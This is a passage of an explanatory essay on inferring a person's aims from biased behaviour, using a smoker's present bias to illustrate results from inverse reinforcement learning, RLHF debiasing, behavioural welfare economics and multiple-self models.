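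Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to a huge mistake about the person's aims, but their proof places the error at exactly the actions that the program observes. They also prove a more hopeful result for cases where, once a higher reward has made an action less attractive, a still higher reward never makes it more attractive again. Under a precise version of this condition, the average squared error in the inferred aims is at most a constant times the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves this upper bound. Their experiments with simulated and human players support this result. It is encouraging if the program models roughly the right bias, but much less so if the program treats the smoker's craving as noise, because the model's error is then large.

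*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the person's behaviour doesn't fit the program's assumptions, some of the resulting error remains however many demonstrations the program is given. But if the program is wrong only about how random the person's behaviour is, it gets the scale of the person's utilities wrong but their order right.

Even knowing an agent's bias may not be enough to tell what it wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents who discount hyperbolically in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. As in the earlier yoga class example, a naive agent may pay for a gym membership and never exercise, while a sophisticated one doesn't join. They also consider a "resolute" agent, which joins and exercises because it sticks to the plan that looked best at the start.

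Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, different aims can lead such an agent to behave in exactly the same way, even though they would lead someone without the bias to behave differently. For example, if the smoker's β is 0.5, a cigarette that brings 4 units of pleasure and 6 of later harm is worth 1 at the time (4 − 0.5 × 6), the same as one that brings 1 unit of pleasure and no harm. Someone who watched only the daily smoking could not tell the two apart, even if they knew β exactly, but an unbiased person would refuse the first cigarette and smoke the second. Watching what the smoker does the evening before would distinguish this pair, but the theorem implies that other pairs would remain indistinguishable.

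*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem when people misperceive results. Suppose two remedies for stress work 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and someone notices only half of the successes. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose remedies work 40 and 20 per cent of the time. Someone who misreads most results will tend to settle on the worse remedy and still look unbiased.

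Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can reveal some biases. If an observer makes a favourite remedy fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias will explain away the failures and keep using it. The test doesn't work on the person who overlooks half of the successes, because they see failures correctly and give up the remedy, as an unbiased person would. It also requires the observer to interfere with someone's life to learn what they want.

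Another approach is to learn a person's biases from tasks where their aims are obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a study that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes one cause of irrational behaviour, imperfect memory, and infers how it affects a particular person. Both methods should work well for errors caused by limited skill or memory, but they would not reveal much about whether the smoker's craving is an error.

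A third approach gives less weight to choices that look biased. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They assume these choices follow the formula for random variation in taste, with the value of each answer multiplied by a number b that measures how reliably people choose the better one. If one answer is better by 2, people choose it 88 per cent of the time when b is 1, but only 55 per cent when b is 0.1. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered b for suspect choices. They trained models on data in which biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones by three to one. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with b fixed at 1 lowered this to 1.8 per cent, while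 training with b adjusted raised it to 67.6 per cent.

The method's success depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. For the types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the adjustment added over 80 percentage points, and for those it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, it added at most one. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which bias can hide, and they acknowledge a risk of paternalism. Their test questions also had an answer that the researchers could mark as unbiased, whereas nobody has such an answer for a choice like whether to smoke.

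### Two discount rates

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate aims from biases. Armstrong has also modelled a person as several subagents, each of which may have its own aims and biases. What the person has just observed determines how much influence each subagent has. The person also has preferences about what kind of person to be, such as a wish to be rational, and occasional introspection moves the whole system towards those preferences.

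*Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* reduces this to two kinds of reward, one long-term and one short-term. At turn t, the person values the future at

R(t) = Σ [R_l(t+τ) × γ_l^τ + R_s(t+τ) × γ_s^τ], for τ = 0, 1, 2, …

where R_l is the long-term reward, R_s is the short-term one, and γ_s is smaller than γ_l, so that short-term rewards fade faster with distance. If both faded at the same rate, the person would never reverse a plan.

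Suppose γ_l is 1 and γ_s is 0.5, and a cigarette has a short-term reward of 4 and a long-term reward of −3. A cigarette today is worth 4 − 3 = 1, one tomorrow is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and one in five days is worth about −2.9. The person therefore smokes today and plans to stop tomorrow. The next day the same calculation applies, so they smoke again.

Armstrong considers three ways to make this person consistent:

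- **Freeze the rewards.** The person keeps today's valuation of every future date. They smoke today and never again, since the short-term reward soon counts for almost nothing.
- **Balance the rewards.** Both rewards fade at the same rate. Every cigarette is now worth 1, so the person smokes for life and even makes long-term plans around it.
- **Follow the person's story about themselves.** Someone who sees smoking as a quirk keeps smoking about as much as before. Someone who sees it as an indulgence smokes a little less, and someone who sees it as a sin stops.

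All three start from the same behaviour. In a comment on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, a reader defends freezing, arguing that an agent designing its own successor would give it the agent's current aims. But the result depends on when the agent freezes its rewards. If the smoker had frozen their rewards yesterday, today's cigarette would be worth −1 and they would not smoke it. Whichever day they chose to freeze them, they would still smoke one last cigarette that day.

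### Counting only unambiguous choices

Some economists try to avoid guessing at hidden aims. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that we count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule doesn't rank smoking the cigarette against not smoking it, because the smoker chooses to smoke when deciding on the spot and chooses not to when deciding the evening before. It can still rank other options. If the smoker never pays £15 for a pack when the same pack is available for £12, the rule counts the cheaper purchase as better.

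The rule can't produce a cycle, even if the person's choices between pairs form one. Suppose A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The person could then never choose B when A was available, C when B was available, or A when C was available. Faced with all three, they couldn't choose any of them, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. The rule also can't rank an option that someone picks from a menu below anything else on that menu.

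Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choice as part of the circumstances and accept that the smoker's choices give conflicting guidance. They don't remove the conflict by treating "a cigarette chosen now" and "a cigarette chosen last night" as different options, because a cigarette chosen by a doctor or a friend would then be yet another option, and the smoker's own choices would give a helper no guidance.

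The drawback is that the rule often ranks neither option above the other. Suppose quitting brings utilities of 6 today and 10 on each of the next two days, while smoking brings 10 today and 4 on each of the next two. With β at 0.5 and δ very close to 1, today's self values quitting at about 16 and smoking at about 14, so even today's self would rather quit. But the rule ranks quitting above smoking only if quitting still exceeds 14 when each day's utility gets half the weight of the day before, and 6 + 5 + 2.5 is only 13.5. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when quitting falls short in this way, some series of decisions would lead the person to smoke even though quitting was available.

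To reach more verdicts, we would have to disregard some of the smoker's choices. Ignoring those made during a craving favours quitting, and ignoring those made in advance favours smoking. Choosing in advance protects people from lapses of self-control, but it may also make it hard for them to appreciate a pleasure properly. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices can't determine which ones to disregard.

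### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many behavioural economists want to know what people would choose if they had full information, attention and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They say these economists attribute people's odd choices to faults in the shell without explaining how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

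In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. The way the experimenters presented the choice seems a poor reason for such a large difference, but this doesn't tell us which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye, so removing Joe's errors would not uncover a hidden preference. This is a strong objection,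 and it connects with the earlier point that an agent's preferences can have gaps without conflicting.

The objection is weaker in the smoker's case, because the smoker has a lasting wish to quit and can explain it, whereas Joe has no settled view about cake. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two systems may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, though they doubt that it suits everyday inconsistencies. They also accept that paying more for identical gas or electricity is a mistake, since the cheaper tariff is better whatever the customer's outlook.

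Infante and colleagues criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman, among others, and he replied by questioning whether purified preferences lack a psychological basis. In *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach differently, by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purifying preferences means making them fit together, it does not require a perfect reasoner inside the person.

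That seems a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it doesn't settle how to resolve the inconsistency. The smoker could become consistent either by quitting or by no longer wishing to quit. As with incoherent credences, we need to know how the conflict arose before we can tell which attitude should change.

### Weights, votes and spokesmen

If the smoker really has two selves, a helper needs some way to combine what they want. Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum of their utilities but doesn't supply the weights. If the planner gets weight w and the doer gets 1 − w, quitting is better when 2w > 4(1 − w), or w > 2/3. This threshold depends on how we compare the two selves' units. If the doer's pleasure counted as 8 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to 0.8. We could weight each self by its influence over behaviour, but then we would endorse whatever the smoker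 already does.

Letting a person's selves vote avoids comparing their units of utility, but the result then depends on how we divide the person. Suppose there is one self for each day of a month. On the 30th, that day's self favours a cigarette and the 29 earlier selves would have opposed it, so the cigarette loses by 29 to 1. If we divide the person into one planner and one doer instead, the vote is a tie. Requiring unanimity gives no verdict in either case. Bernheim and Rangel show that their rule amounts to unanimity when each circumstance brings out a self with its own utility function and every self can choose from every menu. Selves at different times don't meet this condition, because tomorrow's self can't choose what happens today.

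The remaining option is to treat one self's preferences as the person's. The planner is the natural candidate, since it is present throughout and takes the doer's pleasure into account. Economists who treat β as a bias make the same choice without mentioning selves, because they measure the smoker's welfare by utility with β set to 1. But the chosen self can misstate what the person wants. A doctor's presence may lead someone to say that they want to quit, or they may underestimate how much they would miss smoking.

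Asking the smoker during a craving, as well as the evening before, would help. If they defend the cigarette while smoking it, the helper has two conflicting views to weigh. But many addicts regard what they are doing as a mistake even as they do it, in which case both answers favour quitting.
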